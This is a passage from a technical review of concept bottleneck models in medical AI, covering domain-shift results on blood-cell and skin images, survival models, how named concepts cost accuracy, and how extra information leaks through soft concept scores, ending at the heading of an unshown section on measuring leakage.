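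The team trained six versions of the model, combining two kinds of image network with three kinds of task head. It repeated the experiment on skin photographs labelled with 22 concepts, taking the importance ranking from an earlier paper on those labels. The table shows the macro F1 score averaged over the six versions. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so every class counts equally, and a perfect score is 100.

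| Test images | Standard CBM | CBM with clinical ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, same source as training | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Blood cells, Scirep dataset | 70.9 | 73.9 |
| Blood cells, RaabinWBC dataset | 47.1 | 51.9 |
| Skin, same source as training | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Skin, Diverse Dermatology Images | 55.0 | 57.8 |

The ranking made almost no difference on images from the training source. On images from other sources, which for blood cells meant other stains and devices, it helped in all 18 comparisons (six versions on three datasets). Each gain is uncertain on its own, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap in 17 of the 18. Their consistent direction is still some evidence of a real effect, although the comparisons share training and test images and so are not independent.

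Deleting concepts during training might help whatever the ranking, by making the model less dependent on any one input. Pang and colleagues therefore tested a version with a random ranking. It scored 67.4 on Scirep and 52.7 on RaabinWBC, close to the standard model's 66.3 and 54.5. The version with the pathologist's ranking scored 70.5 and 58.4. This supports their view that the content of the ranking matters.

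The penalty rewards a head whose answer depends heavily on each important concept, so if a new stain makes the encoder misread granule colour, the error may change the answer more than it would without the penalty. Also, no real cell produces three zeros as an input, because the probabilities of the colours always add up to 1. The model's response to three zeros may therefore be a poor guide to how it treats an ordinary wrong colour.

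The improvement is small compared with the remaining loss. A model that is almost perfect on images from its own laboratory scores about 52 on RaabinWBC, even with the pathologist's help. These scores measure only the final cell-type prediction, so they don't show whether the concept predictions got worse on the new images or the head misclassified cells whose concepts were still correct.

### Survival from gene activity and clinical records

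A survival model predicts the time until an event such as death or relapse. Its training data are usually incomplete because some patients are still alive when a study ends. If a woman was alive after five years, when the study ended, researchers know that she survived at least that long, but not how much longer. Statisticians call such a record censored. Kirpichenko, Utkin and colleagues (2025), in *Survival Concept-Based Learning Models*, argue that earlier concept-based methods did not handle censored data, and propose two models that do.

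Doctors have long used the Cox proportional hazards model, which describes the hazard, or the risk of the event at time t among patients who have not yet had it:

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(Σ βⱼ xⱼ)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard shared by all patients, xⱼ is a measured feature and βⱼ is its weight. The simplest way to turn this into a concept bottleneck is to replace the measured features with predicted concepts ĉⱼ. In an invented example, the concept "fast-dividing tumour" has a weight of 0.7 and a patient's score is 0.9, which multiplies her predicted hazard by exp(0.63), or about 1.9. If a pathologist shows that the tumour is dividing slowly and sets the score to 0, the multiplier falls to 1 and her predicted hazard drops by almost half.

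*Can interpretability and accuracy coexist in cancer survival analysis?* (Borole, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ConSurv, a concept bottleneck model that predicts a breast cancer patient's risk from clinical data and gene expression, a measure of how active each gene is. The Cox model adds up its inputs, so it misses cases where one feature changes the effect of another. Neural networks can learn these interactions but are hard to interpret. Borole and colleagues claim that ConSurv captures the interactions, gives a biologically meaningful explanation for each prediction and keeps state-of-the-art performance.

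The usual measure of that performance is the C-index. Among pairs of patients whose order of events is known, it is the share in which the model assigned the higher risk to the patient whose event came first. As with the AUC, guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Matching a black box on this measure does not establish that a model loses no accuracy by using named concepts.

One explanation for such a match would be that the concepts are complete, or nearly so. This is hard to achieve for survival, which depends on the tumour, the patient's general health and her treatment. If the concepts leave out information in the data that a black box uses, then by Espinosa Zarlenga's argument the task head can match the black box only if it gets that information from somewhere other than the true concepts. A high C-index would then be a sign of leakage or of a side channel, a path to the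 task head that bypasses the named concepts. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how accurately the model predicts each concept, and how well a head trained on the true concept values ranks the same patients.

There may also have been little accuracy to lose. *CoxKAN* describes a survival model that learns readable formulas and compares it with others on nine real datasets, four of them with genomic markers. The model beat the ordinary Cox model by up to 4% in C-index and matched or surpassed the deep-learning models. The deep-learning models therefore had at most a modest lead on those datasets over the Cox model, which doctors can already read. If the same is true of the breast cancer data, matching a neural network there is a weaker achievement than it would be on tissue slides.

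CoxKAN's formulas use the recorded inputs directly, without a concept layer. Inputs such as age or the activity of a particular gene already have names. A concept layer is most useful when it condenses thousands of gene measurements into a few properties that doctors discuss. But the scores a model infers for such properties can carry information beyond the properties themselves, unlike a recorded age.

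Doctors can also correct some concept scores more easily than others. They can check tumour stage against the patient's record, and they can compare a cell division score derived from gene activity with Ki-67 staining or the number of dividing cells on a slide. But routine care may include no second measurement of the activity of a metabolic pathway, a group of genes that control one chemical process in the cell. ConSurv's claim to keep accuracy therefore needs an independent comparison of its predictions and evidence that its concept scores match other measurements.

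### Dividing the checks among specialists

Probably no single doctor could check every concept in a model that combines slides, scans, genes and health records. Banerji and colleagues base their solution on the multidisciplinary team meeting, known in the United States as a tumour board. Few clinicians can interpret both a radiology scan and a pathology slide, so each specialist reports findings that the others understand, such as the tumour's site, stage, grade and molecular markers, and the patient's age, frailty and other illnesses. The team discusses these findings rather than the raw data. National treatment guidelines typically use the same terms.

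Under the proposal, clinical AI would show these intermediate findings and use them to justify its predictions. A radiologist could then check the stage, a pathologist the grade and a geriatrician the frailty score. Banerji and colleagues connect this with the European Union's AI Act, which calls for high-risk systems to be transparent enough for a person to oversee them.

They prefer this to a system of fixed rules, such as a pneumonia tool that measures how opaque the lungs are and applies set thresholds. Such a tool is easy to follow, but they expect it to perform badly on complicated cases, where doctors most need help. A concept model keeps the shared vocabulary and can still learn from data how the findings combine. The drawback is that no specialist at the meeting is responsible for checking the combination. The pathologist can confirm the grade and the radiologist the stage, but the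 model may still give either one the wrong weight.

The arrangement also works best when the specialists have already made their own findings. If the pathologist has graded the tumour, the team could enter her grade directly and use only the task head, much like an ordinary risk calculator. The concept encoder is more useful when it flags a finding that someone missed, or when a hospital has no specialist available, though then there may be nobody to correct it. The mammogram and lung-nodule model trained on few labels covers only the radiologist's part of such a meeting, and *Train clinical AI to reason like a team of doctors* is a proposal, not a trial of a complete system.

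Leakage would weaken the division of labour between specialists in a way they could not see. Parisini and colleagues describe a biopsy example in which a grade score also carries information about metastasis. The pathologist compares the score with the slide and approves it because the grade is right, while the radiologist has no reason to look at a score for grade, so neither checks the information about metastasis.

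Banerji and colleagues describe models with separate "unknown concepts" for unnamed variation that affects the outcome. A team using such a model could investigate or discard a prediction that depends heavily on these concepts. Banerji's group suggests that the team could also learn what type of data it lacks, but a measure of unnamed information cannot show that by itself. If unknown concepts contributed heavily to a recommendation, an oncologist would know that grade and stage do not account for it, but she would still have to work out whether a scan, a gene test or a better slide would explain it.

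## What restricting a model to named concepts costs in accuracy

A concept model may be less accurate than a black box because it lacks a concept it needs, combines its concepts too crudely, predicts them wrongly, or loses detail when it rounds their scores. Each problem needs a different fix, such as labelling more findings or training a better encoder, so developers learn little from a single figure for the accuracy lost to interpretability.

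### Splitting the gap into four parts

Developers can separate these losses by changing one component at a time and measuring the accuracy after each change.

| Source of loss | Comparison that measures it |
|---|---|
| Missing concepts | Black box on the image, against the best possible head on the true concepts |
| Task head too simple | Best possible head, against the chosen kind of head, both on the true concepts |
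| Errors in predicted concepts | Chosen head on the true concepts, against the same head on soft predicted concepts |
| Rounding | Chosen head on soft predicted concepts, against the same head on hard ones |

Each comparison starts where the one above it ends, so the four differences add up to the whole gap. Suppose a black box is right in 90% of cases, the best head on the true concepts in 86%, and a simple head on the true concepts in 84%. With predicted concepts, the simple head is right in 79% of cases, or 77% if those predictions are rounded. The 13-point gap is then made up of 4 points for missing concepts, 2 for the simple head, 5 for wrongly predicted concepts and 2 for rounding.

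Some of these differences can be negative. If pathologists used a second stain to label the concepts, those labels may contain information that isn't in the image, and a head given them can be more accurate than the black box. If the predicted concepts leak information about the target label, the head may do better with them than with the true concepts. Such gains can offset a loss from missing concepts, so that the total doesn't show it.

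### Missing concepts

The condition for a complete concept set, I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, compares two amounts of uncertainty about the label:

I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, X)

H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once the true concepts are known, and H(Y | C, X) is what remains once the image is known too. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which counts a concept set as incomplete whenever H(Y | C) is above zero. In the biopsy example, the true grade leaves half a bit of uncertainty about therapy, so it is incomplete by this definition even if the image contains no information about metastasis. The relevant condition for the accuracy gap is I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, because a black box cannot use information that the image lacks either.

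In the same example, half a bit corresponds to a 25-point drop in the highest possible accuracy. A head given only the true grade can classify every high-grade patient correctly, since all of them need therapy. Among the low-grade half, either answer is right for only one patient in two. The head is therefore right in at most 50% + 25% = 75% of cases, compared with 100% if it were also given metastasis status.

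A black box would probably fall between these figures. Suppose the trace in the image lets it correctly determine, for 80% of low-grade patients, whether they have metastases. Its accuracy is then 50% + 40% = 90%. Leaving metastasis out of the concepts therefore lowers accuracy by 15 points, and no model given only the biopsy could gain the other 10.

Accuracy can also hide what a concept contributes. Recommending therapy for everybody is right in 75% of cases, the same as using grade, although it takes no information about the patient into account. But the AUC is 0.83 for grade and 0.5 for recommending therapy for everybody.

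In their 2025 study of leakage, Parisini and colleagues measured the effect of missing concepts by training heads on true concept values, first with the full set of concepts and then with some removed. The test used no image encoder.

| Data and task | Concepts kept | Accuracy, full set | Accuracy, reduced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (HAM10K), benign or malignant | 10 of 18 | 0.999 | 0.840 |
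| Birds, 200 species | 22 of 112 | 1.000 | 0.836 |
| Toy table, 2 classes | 2 of 3 | 1.000 | 0.786 |
| Drawings of flat shapes, 8 classes | 3 of 5 | 1.000 | 0.749 |
| Pictures of solid shapes, 12 classes | 4 of 6 | 1.000 | 0.655 |

In the toy example, the label is the majority vote of three yes-or-no concepts, one of which is missing from the model. The two remaining concepts settle the vote when they agree, which happens in about 58% of cases because the concepts are slightly correlated. In the other 42%, the missing concept decides the vote, so the head can only guess and is right half the time. This gives an overall accuracy of 79%.

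The skin test is the closest of the five to cancer care. It uses 6,498 HAM10K images and labels, published by other researchers in 2024, for 18 lesion features. Accuracy fell from 0.999 with all 18 features to 0.840 with ten, but this fall is hard to judge without the share of benign lesions. If 80% were benign, a head that always predicted "benign" would score 0.80, and the ten features would add only 4 percentage points. Removing a different eight features might also have lowered accuracy by more or less. The head received the annotators' labels for the features, so the 0.999 does not show that a model could reach 99.9% from the images.

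The perfect score on birds has a similar explanation. In the usual version of that dataset, each species has one fixed profile of 112 attributes, so the profile identifies the species by construction.

In Espinosa Zarlenga's results for soft CBMs on the bird photographs, leaving concepts out of training lowered accuracy more in independently trained models, whose encoders learn only from concept labels, than in models that allow more leakage. Parisini and colleagues found a related pattern in jointly trained models. Removing concepts lowered accuracy when the weight λ on the concept loss was high, but accuracy stayed roughly level when the weight was low. A developer who checked only the final accuracy of a low-weight model would not notice that concepts were missing.

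### A task head that is too simple

Many developers choose a linear head, which multiplies each concept by a weight and adds the results, because a doctor can read the weights. A linear head can reproduce the biopsy rule, "therapy if high grade or metastasis", with a weight of 1 for each finding and a cut-off of 0.5. But it fails when one finding reverses the meaning of another. For example, many immune cells might indicate low risk and few indicate high risk in one type of tumour, with the opposite true in another type. A linear head has a single weight for immune cells, so it must get at least one of the four combinations of tumour type and immune cell level wrong.

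To test this, Parisini and colleagues added products of concepts to the rules that generate the labels in their three synthetic datasets. The score of a linear head on the true concepts then fell from 1.000 to 0.687 on the toy table, 0.807 on the flat shapes and 0.859 on the solid shapes.

The largest of these falls needs caution. The published toy rule gives a label of 1 when

c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ ≥ 2

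For all eight combinations, this rule is equivalent to "c₃ is present, and so is at least one of c₁ and c₂". A linear head with weights of 1, 1 and 2 and a cut-off of 2.5 reproduces it. Either the head did not learn the best weights or the experiment used a different rule from the printed one. The result for flat shapes is more reliable. Among drawings that have the first concept, one class includes both drawings with all four other concepts and drawings with none of them. Another class includes two mixed combinations that are exact opposites of each other. Both pairs have the same average, so no weighted sum can separate the two classes.

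A linear head given the full set of true concepts was nearly perfect on the skin and bird data, so its simplicity barely reduced accuracy there.

A low score from a linear head can therefore mean that concepts are missing or that the head is too simple. Parisini and colleagues advise training several heads on the true concepts, starting with a linear one and then trying more flexible ones. If a flexible head does much better, the linear head was too simple, but if none does well, the concept set is probably incomplete. This test needs many patients. Eighteen yes-or-no concepts have 262,144 possible combinations, and a flexible head trained on a few hundred patients may fail because its training data include so few of those combinations.

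### Errors and rounding in the predicted concepts

In use, the head receives predicted concepts, and errors in those predictions can reduce accuracy more than leaving concepts out does. In Parisini's test, the head identified 83.6% of birds correctly when given the true values of 22 attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga also kept 22 attributes but trained an independent CBM to predict them from the photographs, and it identified only 47.6% correctly. The two experiments used different heads and perhaps different attributes, so the 36-point difference is a rough estimate of the loss from prediction errors. Still, it is more than twice the 16 points lost by removing 90 attributes.

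That CBM predicted individual attributes well, with an average AUC of 0.94, but small errors add up. If a model got each of 22 attributes right 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 22 right for only 32% of birds. With a longer list, two species differ in more attributes, so the head is more likely to tell them apart despite a few mistakes. Shortening the list therefore removes information and makes the remaining errors more damaging. Such errors probably matter less in choosing between benign and malignant than in choosing among 200 species, since many wrong findings would not change the answer.

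Espinosa Zarlenga also trained a model with a side channel of 500 unnamed values alongside the 22 attributes. It reached 73.3%, so the photographs contained much of the information that the CBM lacked. But missing concepts do not explain all of the 26-point gain, because the unnamed values also help the head when the encoder gets a named attribute wrong.

Rounding concept scores to yes or no discards information about the encoder's uncertainty. Suppose a model for the biopsy example had concepts for both grade and metastasis, and gave a patient a probability of 0.4 for each. Rounding turns both into "no", and the head recommends no therapy. But if the two findings are independent, the chance that the patient has at least one of them is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so therapy is the better answer. A head that receives the soft scores can learn to recommend therapy in such cases. The loss of accuracy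 from rounding is small if few patients have borderline scores. Comparing a soft model with a hard one can exaggerate this loss, because the soft scores may contain leaked information as well as uncertainty about the concepts.

### Hidden concepts that conflict with named ones

A missing concept can also distort the relations between the remaining concepts. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, illustrate this with a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects that moving towards one pole means moving away from the other, but diving into the ocean shortens both distances, which the traveller cannot explain without a concept of depth. They call this kind of contradiction concept frustration, a term borrowed from the physics of magnets.

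In real news headlines, for example, positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both rise with the intensity of the sentiment. If intensity is not on the list of concepts, its influence makes the two named concepts appear less opposed than they should be.

The method for detecting such conflicts compares directions in a network's internal signals. A CBM learns a direction q for each named concept. A sparse autoencoder, which is a network that breaks the signals into many unnamed features without using labels, supplies further directions d. The similarity of two directions runs from −1 to 1:

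sim(q, d) = qᵀFd / √(qᵀFq · dᵀFd)

The matrix F gives more weight to changes that affect the prediction. To compute it, the method trains a black box on the same task and averages p(1 − p)ggᵀ over cases near the decision boundary. Here p is the predicted probability, and g measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each signal. An unnamed feature j frustrates named concepts 1 and 2 when

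sign(sim(q₁, q₂)) ≠ sign(sim(q₁, dⱼ) · sim(q₂, dⱼ))

If feature j matched intensity in the headline example, the left side would be negative and the right side positive. The frustration score for a pair of concepts is the largest absolute value of the product on the right among features that meet this condition.

Parisini and colleagues also derive the best accuracy that a head can reach with only the true named concepts. They assume that all concepts follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, and that the label is 1 when a weighted sum of named concepts, hidden concepts and noise is above zero. The result is

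accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) · arctan √((T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / (T₄ + σ²))

T₁ is the signal in the named concepts alone. T₂ is positive if the correlations between named and hidden concepts strengthen that signal and negative if they weaken it. T₃ is the part of the hidden concepts' signal that the named concepts capture through these correlations, T₄ is the rest, and σ² is the noise.

A simple example has one named and one hidden concept, each with a weight of 1. The named concept has a variance of 1, and T₄ + σ² is also 1. If the two concepts are unrelated, the fraction is 1 and the best accuracy is 75%. With a covariance of 0.5, T₂ is 0.5 and T₃ is 0.25, so the fraction is 2.25 and accuracy rises to 81%. With a covariance of −0.5, the fraction is 0.25 and accuracy falls to 65%. A hidden concept that tends to cancel a named one therefore lowers accuracy more than an unrelated one does. The example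 has too few named concepts for frustration as defined above, but it shows how T₂ affects accuracy.

The researchers then trained models on 600 simulated datasets with 50 concepts, of which 10 to 40 were named. The tasks ranged from depending only on named concepts to depending only on hidden ones.

| Relation of hidden to named concepts | Black-box accuracy | CBM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.935 | 0.783 |
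| Correlated without conflict | 0.936 | 0.718 |
| Correlated with frustration | 0.936 | 0.699 |

Frustration lowered the CBMs' accuracy by about 2 points compared with correlation without conflict, a small drop next to the 15 to 24 points between the CBMs and the black boxes. The formula does not explain this drop well, because T₂, the term through which frustration should mainly act, did not differ significantly between the two correlated settings (p = 0.74). The CBMs also did best with independent concepts, where the named concepts carry no information about the hidden ones and T₃ is zero.

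The encoder is a more likely cause of the extra loss. The average squared error of its predicted concepts was 2.1 with independent concepts, 40.9 with correlation and 63.7 with frustration. The formula assumes true concept values, so at least part of the extra loss probably comes from errors in the predicted concepts.

In the first of two tests on real data, adding intensity as a third concept, alongside positive and negative sentiment, raised a sarcasm detector's accuracy on 28,000 headlines from 0.728 to 0.805. In the second, adding "solid wing pattern" to "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape" raised accuracy on 887 photographs of gulls and terns from 0.639 to 0.755. Frustration fell in both tests, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the gains in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.058 and 0.097). Almost any informative concept would help a model that has only two,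 so crediting the gain to resolving a conflict would require comparing it with the gain from an equally informative concept that causes no conflict.

For a cancer model, a high frustration score could be a sign that the developers' list of concepts is incomplete. They would still need an expert to work out what the unnamed feature represents, and nobody has yet tested this on medical data.

### Whether the loss is avoidable

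In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate than black-box models. She says simple models often do about as well as neural networks on structured data with meaningful features, if researchers prepare the data well. For many datasets, a large number of different models are nearly equally accurate, and she expects a set that large to include one that people can understand. Researchers who understand a model can also find and correct faults in their data, which may make the next version more accurate.

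Rudin claims that an accurate interpretable model often exists. A CBM with a fixed list of concepts has to meet a harder requirement, because it must perform well using only the concepts someone has labelled. In the skin data, a linear head with all 18 features separates benign from malignant lesions almost perfectly, as Rudin would expect. With ten of those features, even a neural network with several layers reaches only 0.840. Rudin could reply that researchers should look for the missing features, so this result does not refute the claim.

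Espinosa Zarlenga doubts that people can usually find a complete set of concepts, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. He adds that models which get their concepts automatically, without expert labels, are still less accurate than black boxes, and concludes that their concept lists must lack information. This last argument is weaker, since such models could also lose accuracy if their concept scores are wrong or if the part that turns those scores into a prediction is too simple.

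In cancer care, Rudin's argument fits best where the inputs already have names, as in a table with age, stage and a few biomarkers. In the CoxKAN comparison, deep-learning models beat the ordinary Cox model only modestly, which is consistent with the argument. It also fits Gleason grading, where pathologists define the label through the concepts. It is less convincing for predicting drug response or survival from a slide, because the useful pattern may not have a name yet. SI-MIL matched its black box at finding colorectal cancers with many mutations, but it used unnamed embeddings to choose the tiles. If developers keep a fixed list of concepts for such tasks, they must accept lower accuracy or let the missing information reach the prediction head another way.

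## How extra information enters a concept score

When a list of concepts omits information the task needs, that information can still reach the task head through the scores for the listed concepts. For example, whether a tumour is classed as high grade depends only on whether its soft score is above or below 0.5. The exact score can vary with other features of the image, and the task head can learn to use that variation.

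### Four scores for two grades

In the biopsy example, "high grade" is the only named concept, but the image also holds a faint trace of metastasis. Suppose training produces an encoder with these scores:

| Grade | Metastasis | Score for "high grade" | Needs systemic therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 0.05 | No |
| Low | Yes | 0.20 | Yes |
| High | No | 0.80 | Yes |
| High | Yes | 0.95 | Yes |

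At a threshold of 0.5, the encoder classifies every patient's grade correctly, so its developers could truthfully report a concept accuracy of 100%. But the head can use a different threshold. If it recommends therapy whenever the score is above 0.1, it is correct for every patient, whereas a head given the true grade is correct for at most 75%. Even a linear head can learn this rule, because the rule is a single cut-off on one score.

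Every patient with a score of 0.20 has a low-grade tumour, and the extra 0.15 is a sign of metastasis. A pathologist who sees the score would probably read it as "low grade, with some doubt" and approve it. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, conclude more generally that a leaking score can no longer be read as the probability that the concept is present.

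### What the two losses reward

For a yes-or-no concept, the usual concept loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the encoder gave to the correct answer. A low-grade patient with a score of 0.05 adds −ln 0.95, or 0.05, and one with a score of 0.20 adds −ln 0.80, or 0.22. The two high-grade groups add the same amounts, so the average loss is 0.137.

Suppose the encoder instead assigned the same scores at random within each grade, so that half of the low-grade patients got 0.05 and half got 0.20, regardless of whether they had metastases. The concept loss would still be 0.137, although the scores would carry no information about metastasis, because the loss depends only on how far each score is from the true grade, not on why it differs. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, identify this as the basic flaw in the design.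 Training makes each concept's internal value predict its concept but does not stop it from encoding other information. They point out that, in the worst case, the value could encode the entire input and still satisfy the concept loss.

Training to reduce the task loss favours an encoder that adds the extra content. An encoder that leaves out the trace of metastasis might score all low-grade tumours 0.05 and all high-grade tumours 0.95. Its head could then do no better than assign each low-grade patient a 50% probability of needing therapy, which gives a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69, for half of all patients. With the four leaking scores, the head can make a correct prediction for every patient with a probability near 100%, so its task loss can approach zero.

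| Encoder | Concept loss | Task loss | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the trace | 0.051 | 0.347 | 0.398 | 0.347 |
| Leaks metastasis | 0.137 | near 0 | 0.137 | 0.001 |

Joint training minimises the total, so it favours the leaking encoder at both settings. The other encoder has the lower total only if λ is above about 4. A subtler leak would add less to the concept loss. If low-grade patients scored 0.05 without metastases and 0.06 with them, and all high-grade patients scored 0.95, the leak would add only 0.003, and λ would have to exceed about 130 before the leak raised the total. These figures assume that the image reveals every metastasis and that the head can use the scores perfectly. To separate 0.05 from 0.06, the head needs a very steep response, which ordinary training may not find.

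*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates the same trade-off with cats and dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, so those two concepts do not distinguish them. But an encoder that recognises a cat can score "fur" slightly higher than "tail", and do the reverse for a dog. This slightly increases the concept loss but greatly reduces the task loss, because the head only has to compare the two scores. A λ below 1 makes the trade-off more favourable.

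### Leakage about the label and about other concepts

The biopsy scores are an example of concepts-task leakage, in which a predicted concept contains more information about the final label than the true concept does. The true grade determines the therapy decision for only half of the patients, while the four scores determine it for all of them.

In interconcept leakage, a predicted concept contains more information about another concept than the true concept does. For example, a model might use a slide and a scan to predict two concepts, "high grade" and "advanced stage". If 30% of patients with low-grade tumours and 60% of those with high-grade tumours have advanced disease, true grade already helps predict stage. A grade score that predicts stage only as well as true grade does is not leaking. But if low-grade tumours score 0.05 at an early stage and 0.20 at an advanced stage, a low-grade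 tumour with a score of 0.20 is certain to be advanced. Only the information beyond the 30% estimate from true grade is leakage.

Interconcept leakage distorts the explanation. The head may take part of the evidence about stage from the grade score, and an oncologist reading the head's weights would then overestimate how much grade matters. If the radiologist corrected the stage, the grade score would still contain information about the old stage. The leakage does not necessarily make the prediction more accurate, because the head can already get the stage from the stage score.

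Parisini and colleagues show both kinds of leakage in a small experiment with the OR rule from the biopsy example, where the label is 1 if at least one of two concepts is present. They trained models jointly with different values of λ and examined the distribution of one concept's scores. As λ fell from 1 to 0.01, scores for cases with the same true value of that concept separated according to the label and the other concept. This range is realistic because Koh and colleagues chose these two values for their knee and bird models.

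The OR rule helps distinguish the two kinds of split. When the first concept is absent, the label is 1 exactly when the second is present, so a split by label is also a split by the second concept. When the first concept is present, the label is always 1, so any split reflects only the second concept and cannot improve the prediction. The gap between 0.80 and 0.95 in the biopsy example is such a split, since all high-grade patients need therapy. It could arise because the trace of metastasis raises the score at either grade.

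*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both kinds of leakage for several designs with automatically discovered concepts. A standard CBM had a concepts-task leakage of 0.052 and an interconcept leakage of 0.012 in a single training run. One design scored close to zero on both measures, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Low leakage is therefore not enough to show that a model's concepts explain its predictions.

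### The first demonstrations

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, retrained Koh and colleagues' knee X-ray models with one concept at a time instead of ten. A single finding, such as bone spurs, should predict the severity of arthritis much less well than all ten. For comparison, they predicted severity from the radiologists' true values. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on the severity scale.

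| Source of the prediction | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent CBM | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten, whichever concept it had, and far better than the true value of that concept would allow. A score trained to represent one finding must therefore have carried much of the X-ray's information about severity. The concept loss was not negligible in this test, since its weight, λ, was 1.

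Margeloiu and colleagues considered the sequential models similar to the true concepts, and reasoned that an encoder trained without the task is not rewarded for learning about it. But in their results, the sequential model had a lower error than the true value for nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09. Some of this difference may be harmless, because radiologists grade a finding in whole steps, and a predicted score between two steps could describe the same finding more precisely.

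They also drew saliency maps for concepts in the bird photographs. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened in both joint and independent models, so the task loss cannot be the only cause. Another explanation is that the bird labels are fixed for each species, so an encoder can recognise the species from the whole bird and infer its leg colour. This shortcut lowers the concept loss as much as looking at the leg does.

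These maps are weaker evidence of leakage than the knee results. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept models. Even an accurate map shows only which pixels influenced a score, not whether the score carries more information than the true concept. Espinosa Zarlenga draws the narrower conclusion from them that an encoder can predict a concept accurately without relying solely on features specific to it. That would still matter to a pathologist, because a grade score based on the tissue around the tumour could be right on most slides but wrong on one where that tissue is unusual.

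A month later, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested what happens when a needed concept is missing. Their label was a majority vote of three concepts, as in the toy table of Parisini and colleagues, but the concepts were independent. A jointly trained CBM with only two of the concepts reached an AUC of 0.999, while a network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875 and an accuracy of 75%. Mahinpei and colleagues put the highest possible accuracy without leakage at about 83%, but the correct limit is 75%, because the two known concepts disagree half the time and the missing third then decides the label. The CBM's accuracy was above 90% whenever λ was 0.1 or less.

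Each of the model's two named scores predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where a score free of leakage would give 0.5. Adding an unnamed value to hold the missing concept did not remove the leakage. The named scores still predicted that concept with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, and the unnamed value often failed to represent it at all.

Makonnen and colleagues attribute leakage to concept sets that do not fully determine the label. The majority-vote experiment suggests that this is the main cause but not the only one. Even when the model had all three concepts, each score predicted the other two with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67, although the true concepts were unrelated. The head also gave one concept more importance than it has in a majority vote. Interconcept leakage can distort explanations in this way.

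### Why sequential training leaves the path open

Concept scores can carry extra information even in sequential training, where the task loss never affects the encoder. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this by training an encoder on images of handwritten digits to predict whether each digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, after removing every 4 and 5 from the data. The correct answer was therefore always no. They then trained a head to tell odd digits from even ones using the two scores. With the true concept values, the expected accuracy was 50%, but the head reached 69%.

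*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar test without 3s and 4s. Accuracy fell from 67.3% with soft scores to 50.5% after rounding them to yes or no, so in this test the useful information was in the exact values.

An encoder divides the space of possible images with a boundary between "yes" and "no". An image's score depends on its distance from that boundary, so two images on the "no" side get different scores if one lies closer to it. In the digit test, the score for "is it a 4?" had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the main direction in which the images differ. That direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The encoder preserved part of the arrangement of the images and the head used that to predict odd or even, so the encoder did not need to learn anything about odd and even numbers.

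Lockhart and colleagues built an artificial dataset that closely resembles the four biopsy scores. It has two clusters of points on each side of the concept boundary, one farther away than the other. The concept is unrelated to the label, so rounded scores gave an accuracy of 49.5%. Soft scores gave 85.6%, because the head could use them to separate the near clusters from the far ones.

The biopsy scores could arise in the same way, without any task loss. On the log-odds scale, 0.05 is −2.94 and 0.20 is −1.39, a difference of 1.56 before rounding, and 0.80 and 0.95 differ by the same amount. An encoder would produce all four scores if the trace of metastasis looked slightly like high-grade tissue and added 1.56 to the log-odds. For a low-grade tumour, the concept loss would be lower with a smaller shift, since 0.05 is a better score than 0.20. But the encoder can remove the shift only if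 it learns to separate the two patterns, and training may stop before it does.

Concept scores can leak information even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues divided images of four digits with random boundaries, called each boundary a concept, and again predicted odd or even. With ten such concepts, accuracy was 73% using yes-or-no values and 83% using soft scores. With 100 concepts, it was 78% and 92%, compared with 99% for a network that used the pixels directly. The growing gap suggests that a long concept list, which helps to make a set complete, also gives a model more room to leak. Leakage also depends on technical choices, such as the range of the scores. In another of their artificial tests, accuracy was 74.5% with the true concepts, 89.5% with scores limited to the range from 0 to 1, and 95.9% with unrestricted scores.

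Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended. Its head is trained only on true values, so it cannot learn what a score of 0.20 usually means. But the encoder is the same as in sequential training, so its scores still contain the extra information, which may affect the head's predictions even though the head was not trained to use it. In the biopsy example, a head trained on true grades gives a 50% probability of therapy at a score of 0 and nearly 100% at 1. If its output rises smoothly between them, patients at 0.20 get a slightly higher probability than patients at 0.05. The head then ranks every patient who needs therapy above every patient who does not, for an AUC of 1, compared with 0.83 for the true grade. If the trace had lowered the grade score instead, so that low-grade patients scored 0.05 with metastases and 0.20 without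 them, the same head would have an AUC of 0.67.

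## Measuring leakage

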